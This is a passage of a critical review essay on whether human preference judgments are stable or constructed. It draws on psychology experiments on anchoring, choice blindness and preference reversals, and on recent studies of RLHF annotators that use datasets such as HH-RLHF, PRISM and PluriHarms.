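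Unlike Converse's coin-tosser, who has nothing to report, Zaller's respondent has more considerations than one answer can express, and each of her answers reflects something she cares about. Similarly, the annotator would pick the list of tasks after picturing the paperwork, but the words of sympathy after picturing the first night alone. Answering from whatever came to mind isn't yet specification, because the respondent hasn't worked out how her considerations bear on this kind of case.

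### Arbitrary starting points, orderly answers

An experiment at MIT's business school shows that a baseless answer can still lead to consistent behavior. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students wrote down whether they would buy it for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A random device determined whether each student would actually get to buy something based on these answers.

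The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Every other product showed a similar gap. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and nearly all of them ranked the better wine above the ordinary one. They seemed to know which products they preferred but not how much any of them was worth to them.

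Such an irrelevant starting number is called an anchor. The students may have been unsure how good the products were, so the next experiments used something they could sample in full. Participants listened to a high-pitched scream through headphones for 30 seconds. The experimenters asked one group whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and another group whether they would for 50 cents. Participants then named the lowest real payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group asked for 60. Both groups asked for more when the sound lasted longer, in sensible proportions. The gap between the groups did not close over nine rounds.

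Ariely and colleagues think that a person's first answer becomes a precedent. Before giving it, she may have only a range of acceptable prices, but once she settles on one, for whatever reason, she keeps later answers in line with it. They tested this by giving participants three different sounds and a new anchor before each. One group saw anchors of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other saw them in reverse order. The first anchor influenced answers to the third sound more than the latest one did. The group that had started at 90 cents and just seen 10 asked for 63 cents, while the group that had started at 10 and just seen 90 asked for 45.

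These precedents seem to affect only a narrow range of judgments. In one version with social security numbers as anchors, participants with high numbers demanded much more money to listen to the sounds. But the anchor made no detectable difference when they ranked the sound against nuisances such as missing a bus or spilling an ice cream. Ariely and colleagues reported in a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it.

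Researchers disagree about how strong anchoring effects are. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak effects when they repeated the experiment with ordinary goods, and none with lotteries, according to an abstract reproduced in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects*. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) reports that anchors reliably affect people's estimates of facts, such as how many African countries belong to the United Nations, but that studies of what people would pay have had inconsistent results. So the threefold differences in the MIT classroom are probably not typical. The pattern of orderly answers around an arbitrary starting point doesn't depend on how large those differences are, but if anchors barely move most people's valuations, fewer of those valuations can have been arbitrary.

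### How long a new preference lasts

In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) tested whether people keep a preference they constructed for one decision. They asked 28 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to imagine waiting for a job offer and to rate the desirability of various job features from −5 to +5. The students then received two imaginary offers. One had a short commute and a private office, but a slightly below-average salary and very little vacation. The other paid $1,400 more and gave more vacation, but had a longer commute and a cubicle.

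By the time the students chose a job, their ratings had shifted to favor it. Those who took the better-paid job now minded the cubicle less and valued the salary more. On a combined measure of how far the ratings favored the chosen job, the average rose from 0.41 before the offers to 0.95 at the decision. A week later it was 0.10, not significantly different from the starting value. Ratings of how much each feature mattered showed a similar but less clear pattern.

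In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, Simon and colleagues tested for the effect again 10 to 15 minutes after the decision. The effect had disappeared in three of the four groups. The fourth group, students who had picked the better-paid job in the first pair, still favored that job's features. The researchers had no clear explanation for this, but guessed that giving up comfort for money took more conscious thought.

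This suggests that much preference construction is temporary, helping people get through a hard decision and then fading. But the students' first ratings already leaned toward the job they would choose, and the decision only exaggerated that leaning. The experiment also gave them little reason to hold on to any conclusions they had reached. Before the final ratings, they learned that both companies had moved out of state, and the questions were then about cubicles and commutes in general. A student who had concluded that salary should come first *in a first job with these prospects* might not have shown it in those ratings. Simon and colleagues expect changes to last longer when people are new to the features or keep returning to the decision.

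In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) studied preferences in a new domain. They asked 84 students to judge unpleasant sounds that differed in loudness, length and the number of points earned for listening, which counted toward pay. At first, one group only read descriptions of the sounds, and a second also heard them. A third made easy choices, in which one sound was as loud and as long as the other but earned fewer points. The fourth made hard choices, in which students had to accept more noise to earn more points. Everyone then chose between new sounds in 45 pairs and afterward rated all of them.

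Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a student's choices contradicted her final ratings. Students who had begun with hard choices showed no significant trend, while the other three groups grew more consistent. This fits the idea that the hard-choice group had largely settled their preferences already. The evidence that starting with hard choices helped is modest, though, since the planned comparisons of total contradictions found no significant differences. The result for confidence was clearer. Students who had begun with easy choices were surer of their preferences than those who had begun with hard ones, apparently because the easy start had taught them that choosing was easy. Hoeffler and Ariely nonetheless interpreted the easy-choice group's preferences as less stable.

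In another of their studies, 39 students made 12 choices among sets of three microwave ovens and then rated each oven. They contradicted their ratings in 60% of the first six choices and 49% of the last six, and they decided faster as they went on. Random choices would contradict the ratings about two-thirds of the time, so the first six choices were only slightly more consistent than chance. The last six were also made closer in time to the ratings, so they might have matched them better even if the students' preferences had not stabilized.

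Amir and Levav argue in *Choice Construction Versus Preference Construction* (2008) that people who choose repeatedly in one context may learn how to solve that kind of choice without learning how much each attribute matters to them. For example, the options often include a decoy, which is plainly worse than one of the others and makes that one look more attractive. Someone can learn to pick the option that beats the decoy and seem consistent until the decoy is removed. An annotator who has learned that the longer of two replies is usually better could likewise choose consistently without learning how much each quality of a reply matters to them.

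*Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* (2015), a paper on decoys, notes that reports of how long constructed preferences last range from the few minutes in Simon's experiment to several years.

### Defending a choice one did not make

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University interfered with preferences more directly in an experiment published in *Science* in 2005. On each trial, a participant looked at photographs of two women's faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. On 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. The rest of the time, they explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, sometimes citing features that only this face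 had.

The researchers named this choice blindness, and it extends to taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) set up a supermarket stall where shoppers tried two jams or two teas and said which they preferred. The shoppers then sampled what they thought was their favorite again and explained the choice, but the researchers had rigged the containers so that the second sample came from the rejected product. Shoppers detected at most a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they missed about half. An incentive made no difference to how often they noticed, the British Psychological Society reported, so they weren't simply unmotivated. Other researchers have since extended the method to investments and pensions, in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*.

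A swap can affect people's choices even after the conversation about it ends. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) had participants go through the faces again after the card trick. People who had accepted the wrong face became more likely to choose it the second time, when nobody was deceiving them. The Lund group describes this as a pronounced change of preference in its *Choice Blindness summary* (2011).

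So when someone gives a reason for a choice and later repeats the choice, the reason may have come after the first choice and then led the person to repeat it. Choosing between two faces is an extreme case, because most people have little to say about why one stranger looks better than another. An annotator who has compared two long replies on a serious subject may know her reasons better, but it would take experiments on annotators to find out.

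### Were the preferences there all along?

Plott still believed that people have consistent preferences, even though his experiments with Grether had failed to make the reversals go away. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people may not know their preferences in an unfamiliar setting and need practice, feedback and something at stake to discover them. On this view, their first answers look muddled because they are still working out what they prefer, and psychologists have mostly studied people at this early stage.

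Some evidence favors Plott. Slovic reports that two research teams eventually eliminated preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Hoeffler and Ariely's students also grew more consistent with practice. But constructed preferences would also become consistent if people learned to stick to a precedent. Someone facing penalties can learn to bring her prices into line with her choices, whether or not the result reflects anything she wanted beforehand.

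A better test is whether people who start from different valuations end up at the same one. If they are discovering preferences they already had, the effect of an arbitrary anchor should fade. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions in which groups of six to eight people bid for the chance to be paid for listening to the scream. Within each group, the bids moved closer together over nine rounds. But the bids of groups with a 10-cent anchor and groups with a $1 anchor did not converge, and people in the high-anchor groups earned an average of 59 cents per sound, compared with 8 cents in the low-anchor groups. An observer who saw only one group might well have thought its members were discovering what silence was worth to them.

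Nine rounds is a short time, and Plott could reply that a strange noise in a laboratory is a poor model of things people care about. Itamar Simonson made a similar point in 2008, arguing that people have inherent preferences as well as constructed ones. Inherent preferences are fairly stable dispositions to like or dislike things, including things a person has never come across. For example, someone may sleep better on a firm pillow before she has ever tried one, even if a shop could easily persuade her to buy a medium one. Fehige's theory that something can be dear to us before we have thought about it has much the same structure.

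*The Synthesis of Preference*, a comment on Simonson's article, agrees that many real-world preferences are inherent or stable. It warns that controlled experiments may exaggerate how much preferences are constructed, and that most of them measure only immediate effects. This criticism is fair, because researchers who want to show that context matters have good reason to choose options that people value almost equally. Nobody would expect a social security number to change how much a parent values a child's safety.

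*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply from the other side, argues that theories of construction never ruled out stability, because a person can build the same preference every time from the same materials. It also calls Simonson's notion of an inherent preference unclear, because context can affect how much someone enjoys a thing as well as how much she expects to enjoy it. If the pillow feels better in a good hotel, her disposition doesn't determine a single answer to whether she likes it.

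Both sides can accept that some preferences existed beforehand and others didn't, and the proportions surely differ between kinds of choice. An annotator who compares a correct answer to a factual question with an incorrect one is probably reporting a preference she already had. Simonson's argument is weaker for the two replies to the bereaved user. Someone who is disposed to sleep well on a firm pillow can find that out by lying on one, but the annotator will have no comparable experience, because she will never receive either reply in the situation it was written for.

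### Settled ends or artifacts of the question?

The social security anchors are the clearest artifacts in this literature, since no student would say that a keyboard was worth $56 because of her own identification number. But specification is hard to recognize by its effects in the prices students gave afterward. A student who prices an ordinary wine at $25 and therefore prices a better one higher is applying an earlier decision to a new case, as someone with a genuine standard would. The researchers had to vary the anchor from person to person to find out that the earlier decision had no basis.

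*Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (2018), by McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, suggests a more charitable reading of some other context effects. It argues that people in experiments often face unfamiliar options and may learn something relevant about them from the context, so responding to it can be reasonable. A shopper who knows nothing about tents might sensibly infer from the range on display what counts as a large one. Unlike the student with the keyboard, she could learn how the display had affected her and still stand by her choice.

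Researchers have rarely asked participants whether they would stand by their answers, but Lichtenstein and Slovic did. They interviewed 11 of the men who had reversed their preferences with real money at stake, and pressed them to change their minds. If a man wouldn't, the experimenter walked him through a series of trades in which he would buy the long shot at his own price, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell that at his own lower price. He would then be back where he started with less money, and the experimenter could repeat the trades. Six of the men changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one after hearing about the trades, and two refused to change.

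Lichtenstein and Slovic released a transcript of one of the two. The student preferred a bet with 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points to one with 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600, but he priced the safer bet at 400 and the long shot at 550. He followed the trades, laughed, saw that he had lost 149 points and admitted that he might change something. But when the experimenter pointed out that he would have to price the long shot below 400, he said he would do so only to make himself "look rational", because it was worth more than that. He said he would still be happier playing the safer bet, since he would be a "sure winner".

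For each of the nine who gave way, at least one of the answers was plausibly an artifact, though a determined experimenter may get people to concede when they have nothing to retract. The student who held out is harder to classify. He had a reason for each answer. He thought about a third of 1,600 was a fair price, and he liked to play for a sure thing. The two questions apparently brought out two different aims, and he endorsed both. He never decided which aim should govern when they conflicted, a decision that would have been a specification.

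Another experiment in Slovic's review is closer to the annotator's situation. Participants chose between an improvement in air quality and a better computer, and also said how much money each was worth to them. In 41% of cases, they chose the clean air but put a higher price on the computer. The researchers had predicted this because they thought that choosing makes people look for reasons, and that the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler. A participant may have sincerely concluded that everyone's health matters more than her own convenience, or she may equally have picked the answer that sounded better. The experiment recorded her choice and her prices, but not what standard she applied, if any.

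Hoeffler and Ariely's hard choices are perhaps the best candidates for specification. Students who had never thought about how much noise they would accept for a given number of points had to work it out, and they then faced sounds they had not heard before. Even here, a rule such as "never take the loudest one" would make a student more consistent without expressing anything she cared about.

Most of these tasks also left participants little to specify. They already knew that they wanted to win money or avoid a horrible noise, and lacked only an exchange rate between the two. Few had a goal like "be helpful", whose meaning they could settle in different ways. The measurements are limited too. Random assignment can establish that an anchor moved a group's average price, but not what any one member would accept as a reason. When a student's feelings about cubicles return to normal after fifteen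 minutes, her ratings would look the same whether she had abandoned a standard, forgotten it or never had one.

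## Experiments on people comparing outputs for training

Since 2024, researchers have run experiments like the psychologists' on annotation and similar tasks. They change one thing, such as the question or the information on the screen, and measure how much the answers change.

### Showing people the reply they rejected

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for choice blindness in RLHF. Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific, a site for paid online studies, and gave each of them 20 pairs of short replies from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons. Participants read the context and both replies side by side, then selected the better reply. On ten of the 20 trials, a new page appeared within a second with one reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and participants were asked to explain why. On four of those ten trials, the page showed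 the reply they had rejected. The page had no A or B label and did not show the other reply, so participants could catch the swap only by remembering what they had chosen.

Participants caught 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 caught none. Wu counted a swap as caught only if the participant's written explanation made clear that the reply wasn't the one they had chosen, as in "This is not the answer I selected." Complaints about the reply's quality didn't count.

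The other 182 explanations fall into three groups. In 69, participants drew on the reply they originally chose. One participant praised a detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was in the reply she chose but not in the one shown to her. In 42, participants drew on the swapped reply, for instance by praising a list of steps that their original choice lacked. The remaining 71 were too vague to trace to either reply ("Good response. I like it"). Language models did the initial sorting, which was then checked by hand. Three more models audited the explanations that seemed to draw on the swapped reply and reclassified 13 of them.

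In Wu's main illustration, a user asks why people call Lucifer the morning star. One participant chose a reply that traced the name to the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky and came to be associated with the Devil. The next page showed the other reply, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. This reply was inaccurate and barely answered the question, but the participant explained that it was "specific and accurate" and cited the part about brightness.

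### What a missed swap can show

Wu concludes from this experiment, and from others on AI judges and reward models, that how preferences are elicited shapes the preferences that go into RLHF. But the swaps provide little evidence about how people chose. Each participant clicked on a reply before the page changed, so the swap could affect only the explanation and not the click, which is the label in ordinary annotation.

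A participant may have had a good reason for her choice and then forgotten which reply she had preferred. The texts were unfamiliar, she saw 20 pairs, and Wu's filter allowed pairs whose wording differed by little more than a tenth.

Some of the 39 people who never objected may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Nine of them described it in a questionnaire after the task, though perhaps some worked it out only when the questionnaire made them think about it. But Wu admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 95%, and someone who depends on such a rating has a reason not to object. Wu also cites a study of pupil size which suggests that some people register a swap without reporting it. Wu argues that this doesn't matter in practice because annotation platforms record clicks, not pupil size. It does matter for whether people have reasons for their choices, since someone who knows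 which reply she chose and says nothing about the swap may also know why she chose it.

A reason can also fit both replies. Suppose the annotator picks the list of tasks for the bereaved user, and the next page shows the sympathetic reply as her choice. If she writes that it is kind, she isn't necessarily making that up, because she could have thought so all along and still judged the list more helpful. The participant in the morning star case may have wanted a specific and accurate answer from the start, then carelessly applied that standard to whichever reply was on the page.

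The 69 explanations that trace back to the original choice count against the strongest reading of the experiment, that people have no reasons until asked and then use whatever is in front of them. These participants defended the reply they had chosen even though the other one was on the screen. Together with the 18 objections, that makes 87 explanations with some trace of the original choice, about twice as many as the 42 that followed the swapped reply. These traces don't show that participants had a standard for choosing, though, since a person can remember a detail about Columbus without having chosen because of it. The 71 vague explanations are hard to interpret. Wu found that explanations for undetected swaps were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write, but sorted only the swap trials by content, so nobody knows how often the same people were just as vague about replies they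 really had chosen.

The experiment casts more doubt on the practice of asking annotators for their reasons afterward. In 21% of the swaps, a participant gave a specific, plausible reason based on the text she had just rejected. So the first test for specification, asking the annotator why she chose B, is weak on its own. An investigator could strengthen it by leaving both replies on the screen, or by having people state their criteria before they choose, as Wu recommends.

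Wu also compared the participants' choices with the labels already in HH-RLHF. They agreed 56.1% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The dataset's own researchers and annotators had agreed about 63% of the time. Wu takes the low agreement as a sign that many labels may be unstable, but the two sets of labels come from different people, who might have firm and opposite views. They may also have been answering different questions, since HH-RLHF combines comparisons for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and Wu asked only which reply was better.

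### Steering people toward a rule

Any method that learns people's values from their choices has to assume a rule for how those values lead to choices. Researchers usually look for the rule that fits people best. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead got people to follow the rule that the algorithm assumes.

Participants learned how many points everything in a simple grid game was worth, then compared short routes taken by a delivery van. The partial return rule compares routes by the points the van scores along them. The regret rule compares them by how far the van's moves fall short of the best possible play, so it also takes into account what the van can still earn.

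In the paper's illustration, each move costs a point, a coin earns one, and reaching the destination earns 50. Suppose two vans start five squares from the destination and each makes three moves. The first drives away from the destination and picks up two coins, scoring −1. The second drives straight toward it and picks up nothing, scoring −3. The first route is better by partial return. But the second is better by regret, because the second van needs only two more moves and can finish with 45 points, while the first needs eight and can finish with 41 at most. Someone asked which route she prefers could reasonably use either rule.

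In the first study, with about 40 people per group, the screen showed each route's score, the figures for its regret, or neither, depending on the group. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers. No developer could show these numbers in practice, because calculating them requires the values the developer is trying to learn. In the second study, ten people per group learned to compute one of the quantities and practiced with feedback on whether their choices were correct. The third study, with nine people per group, changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the others answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

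The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the rule the researchers were aiming for.

| What changed | Rule | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | Partial return | 48.6 | 75.3 |
| Numbers on the screen | Regret | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7 | 75.5 |
| Training | Regret | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8 | 65.2 |
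| Question | Regret | 69.9 | 68.7 (not significant) |

Displaying the numbers had a large effect even without instructions. Rewording the question moved choices by ten points in one case and made no detectable difference in the other, where people already tended to follow the rule. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, a question written to favor a third rule significantly shifted choices toward regret instead.

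The training result is weaker than it looks, because the trained groups were also asked a different question at the end. The group trained on partial return was asked "which path has the highest score so far?" A participant can answer that correctly while preferring the other route. Training also didn't always carry over to a new game. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a rule in the van game and then had them compare routes in a game set in space, matches with partial return rose from 60% to 86%, but matches with regret stayed at 73%. The people trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect fatigue.

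### Did people's values change, or only their answers?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues maintain that they changed how people express their values, not the values themselves. They had to rule out that the displays and lessons only taught people the game's point system better. If that were so, one group's choices should have fit both rules best, but in the display and training studies, each group's choices fit its own target rule best.

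This is good evidence that people hadn't just learned the points better, but it doesn't show that they still cared about the same things. The researchers supplied the values, checked that participants understood them, and then analyzed everyone's choices assuming those values were behind them, so the analysis couldn't detect a change in what participants wanted. Testing for one would require a separate measure of what people want, such as letting trained participants drive the van for real money to see whether they now chase coins.

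The closest thing in the data is a survey after the training study, which asked how often people agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. So people trained on partial return mostly followed a rule they agreed with only about half the time. This supports the researchers' view, and it also means some of those labels would fail the test of endorsement on reflection. The high rating for regret is ambiguous. Many participants probably already favored that rule, since untrained people followed it in 69% of their choices. Others may have concluded during the lessons that the rule captured what makes a route good, which would be specification. We can't tell these explanations apart from twenty people's ratings, taken once at the end.

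The van game also has an official aim, scoring points, so it makes sense to ask whether an answer expresses that aim well. The bereaved user's request has no point system, so asking the annotator a new question could change what they take help to mean. The size of that effect is unknown. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that their rules largely coincide when people judge single replies instead of sequences of moves, so the figures from the game don't carry over to most chatbot annotation.

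### Purpose, labels, wording and effort

Sometimes people change their answers because they know what the answers are for. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report five studies using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. People who knew their decisions would train an AI system decided differently, to teach it the behavior they wanted. They continued to do so when they were no longer training anything. A participant who rejects an unfair offer because she wants AI to be fair would presumably stand by that reason, so this influence of the setting is not an artifact. But a developer would be wrong to treat her decision as a report of how she normally plays.

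Being told who wrote a text also affects which one people choose. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had 556 people compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in 99 styles, with versions by GPT-4. Participants picked the passage that better matched a given style. They chose the AI version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with accurate labels, and 61.5% with the labels reversed. The texts were the same in all three conditions, and authorship has no obvious bearing on whether a passage sounds like Cockney. But a reader who trusts the label might reason that Queneau invented these exercises and probably knew what he was doing. Her choice is an artifact of the label if she would no longer defend it after learning that the label was false.

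There is little direct evidence on the effect of wording. A small survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri et al., 2026) asked 15 people to rate how harmful some prompts were on a scale of 1 to 100, rather than to compare replies. For two pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the average ratings differed by 17.7 points, but the difference was statistically significant for only one pair.

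Developers sometimes reassure themselves by checking that their averages are reproducible. For *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot replies, annotators compared the same replies with and without an advertising label. The researchers repeatedly split the judgments into random halves, and the halves agreed almost perfectly (reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it). This shows that more judgments collected in the same way would give much the same averages, but it can't reveal an influence that all the annotators share, because both halves would contain it.

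The effort an answer requires can also affect which answer people give, at least in factual tasks. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants tended to accept more wrong figures when they had to supply the correct number for any error they flagged. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. Each figure was either right or wrong, so the extra errors can't be described as changes of opinion. Requiring a written reason for only some answers might have a similar effect on comparisons, where it would be much harder to detect.

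Nobody seems to have tested fatigue this carefully. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled the sentiment of texts in seven batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and their agreement fell most steeply in the late batches, where long runs became more common. They may have been clicking without thinking as they tired. But the study had only three people and no control group, so other explanations are possible.

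### Rating replies one at a time or in pairs

Preference reversals appeared when people chose between two bets and then priced each one separately. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) ran the nearest equivalent for annotation in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data in two ways. In one task, a student rated each reply on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, the student saw both replies and chose A, B or neither. The instructions asked about "quality" and deliberately left the word undefined.

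The researchers worked out which reply each student's ratings favored and compared it with her direct choice. The two matched in 60% of cases. Two different students comparing the same pair made the same choice in 59% of cases. By this measure, a student's own ratings predicted her choice about as well as a classmate's choice did.

That overstates the conflict, because many of the mismatches involved a tie. A student might give both replies a 4 and then prefer A when she saw them together. Students contradicted themselves, favoring A in one task and B in the other, in only 12% of cases, while two students comparing the same pair contradicted each other in 19%. So the format changed a fair number of answers but didn't erase the students' individual views.

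Students chose the first reply more often than the second, by 43% to 37%, but order doesn't seem to have been responsible, because they had also given the first replies higher marks when rating each reply on its own.

The format also affected which items people disagreed about. The pairs that two students disagreed on in one task were seldom the pairs they disagreed on in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item. Chance must account for some of this difference between tasks, because with only two students per pair, a single careless answer can make an item look divisive.

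A student who had never decided what quality meant could have decided differently in the two tasks. When she sees a reply on its own, she may ask whether it is correct. When she sees it beside a warmer reply that is equally correct, she may notice its coldness and decide that tone counts, or she may just react to the contrast. The students did the two tasks at different times, so some of their answers might have changed even if the format had stayed the same.

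## Repeated judgments: how often people answer the same question differently

Most preference datasets record an annotator's judgment of a pair only once, so they can't show whether she would give the same answer again. A few researchers have studied repeated judgments and found that people change their answers fairly often, especially in hard cases. Researchers disagree about what these changes mean.

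### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds and recommend a different treatment for each.

| Kind of answer | What it tells a developer about values | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Nothing | Large swings on the same item, where the content gives no plausible basis for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
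| Constructed preference | A little, for the context in which the person answered | Different answers to equivalent wordings | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Nothing | Ratings that make no sense, such as high marks for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | Most, though the view may not be firm yet | Similar answers over time, across wordings and on related items | Train on it, and keep track of disagreement between people |

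They use "artifact" mostly for confusion and inattention, which is narrower than an artifact of the query. They class answers that depend on surface wording as constructed preferences.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose that developers check consistency by repeating an item in a later session, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, or comparing an annotator's answers to different items that involve the same value. Repeating items is the simplest check. On a task with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of the items adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. But Ghafouri and colleagues accept that repeats alone can't distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, since both produce inconsistent answers.

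### The greeting and the role model

They tried the scheme on two existing datasets. The first was PRISM, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and collected 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them.

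Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where the same person rated two identical replies at least 15 points apart. Both replies had to come from the same model and answer identical messages. The researchers found 44 such cases, with an average gap of 35 points.

One annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers called this a non-attitude, because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain such different ratings. Another annotator gave 87 and 54 to a reply that declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, because the reply could seem either balanced or evasive. An annotator gave 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the user's message, and the researchers concluded that she probably hadn't read it carefully when she gave it 47. In all, they counted 25 non-attitudes,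 14 constructed preferences, 4 artifacts and 1 genuine but unsettled preference.

The 57% figure for non-attitudes doesn't apply to annotations in general, because the researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how common each kind is overall. They drew the cases from a set of 683 near-identical pairs, of which 136, or 20%, differed by 15 points or more. In an appendix that uses a much larger pool of similar pairs, the figure is 55%, so the estimate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

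The researchers also sorted the cases partly by content, since all 44 had failed the same check. They considered, among other things, the type of message and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They then found that all 18 cases with generic content were non-attitudes and that none of the subjective or value-laden ones were. This pattern is largely a result of how they assigned the categories, though they take it as evidence that the categories are meaningful.

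Some of the categories are hard to tell apart. The one "genuine" case was a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, which an annotator rated 63 and 85. It is hard to see why those ratings reflect a real but unsettled view, while 87 and 54 for the role-model answer reflect a preference formed on the spot. Even the ratings of the greeting have more than one possible explanation. "Hi there! How can I help you today?" can be judged a perfect greeting, an unremarkable one, or useless to someone who wants information. The annotator may have had no view, or she may never have settled what "perfect" means for small talk. Either way, a developer would learn little from her ratings.

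PRISM's design also means that some of these pairs of ratings may come from identical replies shown together. Kirk and colleagues explain that up to four different models answered a participant's opening message. After that, she saw two replies at a time, both from the model she had rated highest. A single model can easily give the same stock reply twice, word for word. One of the 44 cases is a reply to a user who said thank you for some advice. The reply mentions tips on investing money and was rated 100 and 50. These ratings seem more likely to come from two identical replies side by side than from the same exchange on two separate occasions. If so, the annotator may have moved the sliders apart because the task seemed to require a winner, and the gap isn't evidence of change over time. This can't fully explain the greeting, because one model's reply could only have received three ratings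 if it appeared on at least two screens.

### Two ways of asking for the same thing

The second dataset can be used to test whether wording changes people's answers. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate how harmful the same 150 prompts were, once per prompt, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of these prompts that they judged equivalent. In 16.7% of the comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were more than 30 points apart.

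The share varied a lot between pairs. It was 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about finding security flaws in an app, and 24% for two requests about tampering with a nuclear reactor. One annotator gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0.

But only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and these aren't exactly equivalent. The first reactor prompt asks how to override the boron controls and increase reactivity rapidly, "ignoring alarms". The second asks for a plan to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. Both are dangerous, but the second sounds a little more like it comes from an engineer with a production target. The average ratings were 80 and 65, so annotators as a group saw a difference too. A gap of 100 points is still very hard to justify, but the requests seem to have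 different purposes, which might have given an annotator a reason for a smaller gap.

In four more pairs, the researchers thought one prompt should clearly be rated more harmful. In 7.9% of those comparisons, an annotator rated the other prompt more harmful by over 15 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat, and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. Those ratings don't seem to fit any sensible standard of harm, though she may have misread the scale.

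### What happens when developers drop inconsistent annotators

In the paper, removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. This suggests that many safety labels depend on people who don't really know what they think, but the filter didn't compare annotators' answers to repeated questions.

Instead, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or harm to children. For each annotator, they calculated how much her ratings varied within a theme, then divided by how much they would vary in a random selection of the same number of prompts:

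inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance of her ratings in a random group

A ratio near 1 means her ratings within a theme are about as spread out as her ratings in general. The researchers take this as a sign that she has no stable view of the theme.

A more innocent explanation is that prompts on one theme differ in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues built this variation into the dataset by having a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. They then selected prompts from across the range, with extra weight on the middle.

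Suppose two annotators rate the same five privacy prompts, and each one's ratings over the whole dataset have a variance of 900. The first gives 88, 90, 92, 94 and 96, so the variance of her five ratings divided by 900 is about 0.01. The second gives 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80, for a ratio of about 0.63. The first counts as far more consistent, but the second may have noticed that some requests were worse than others.

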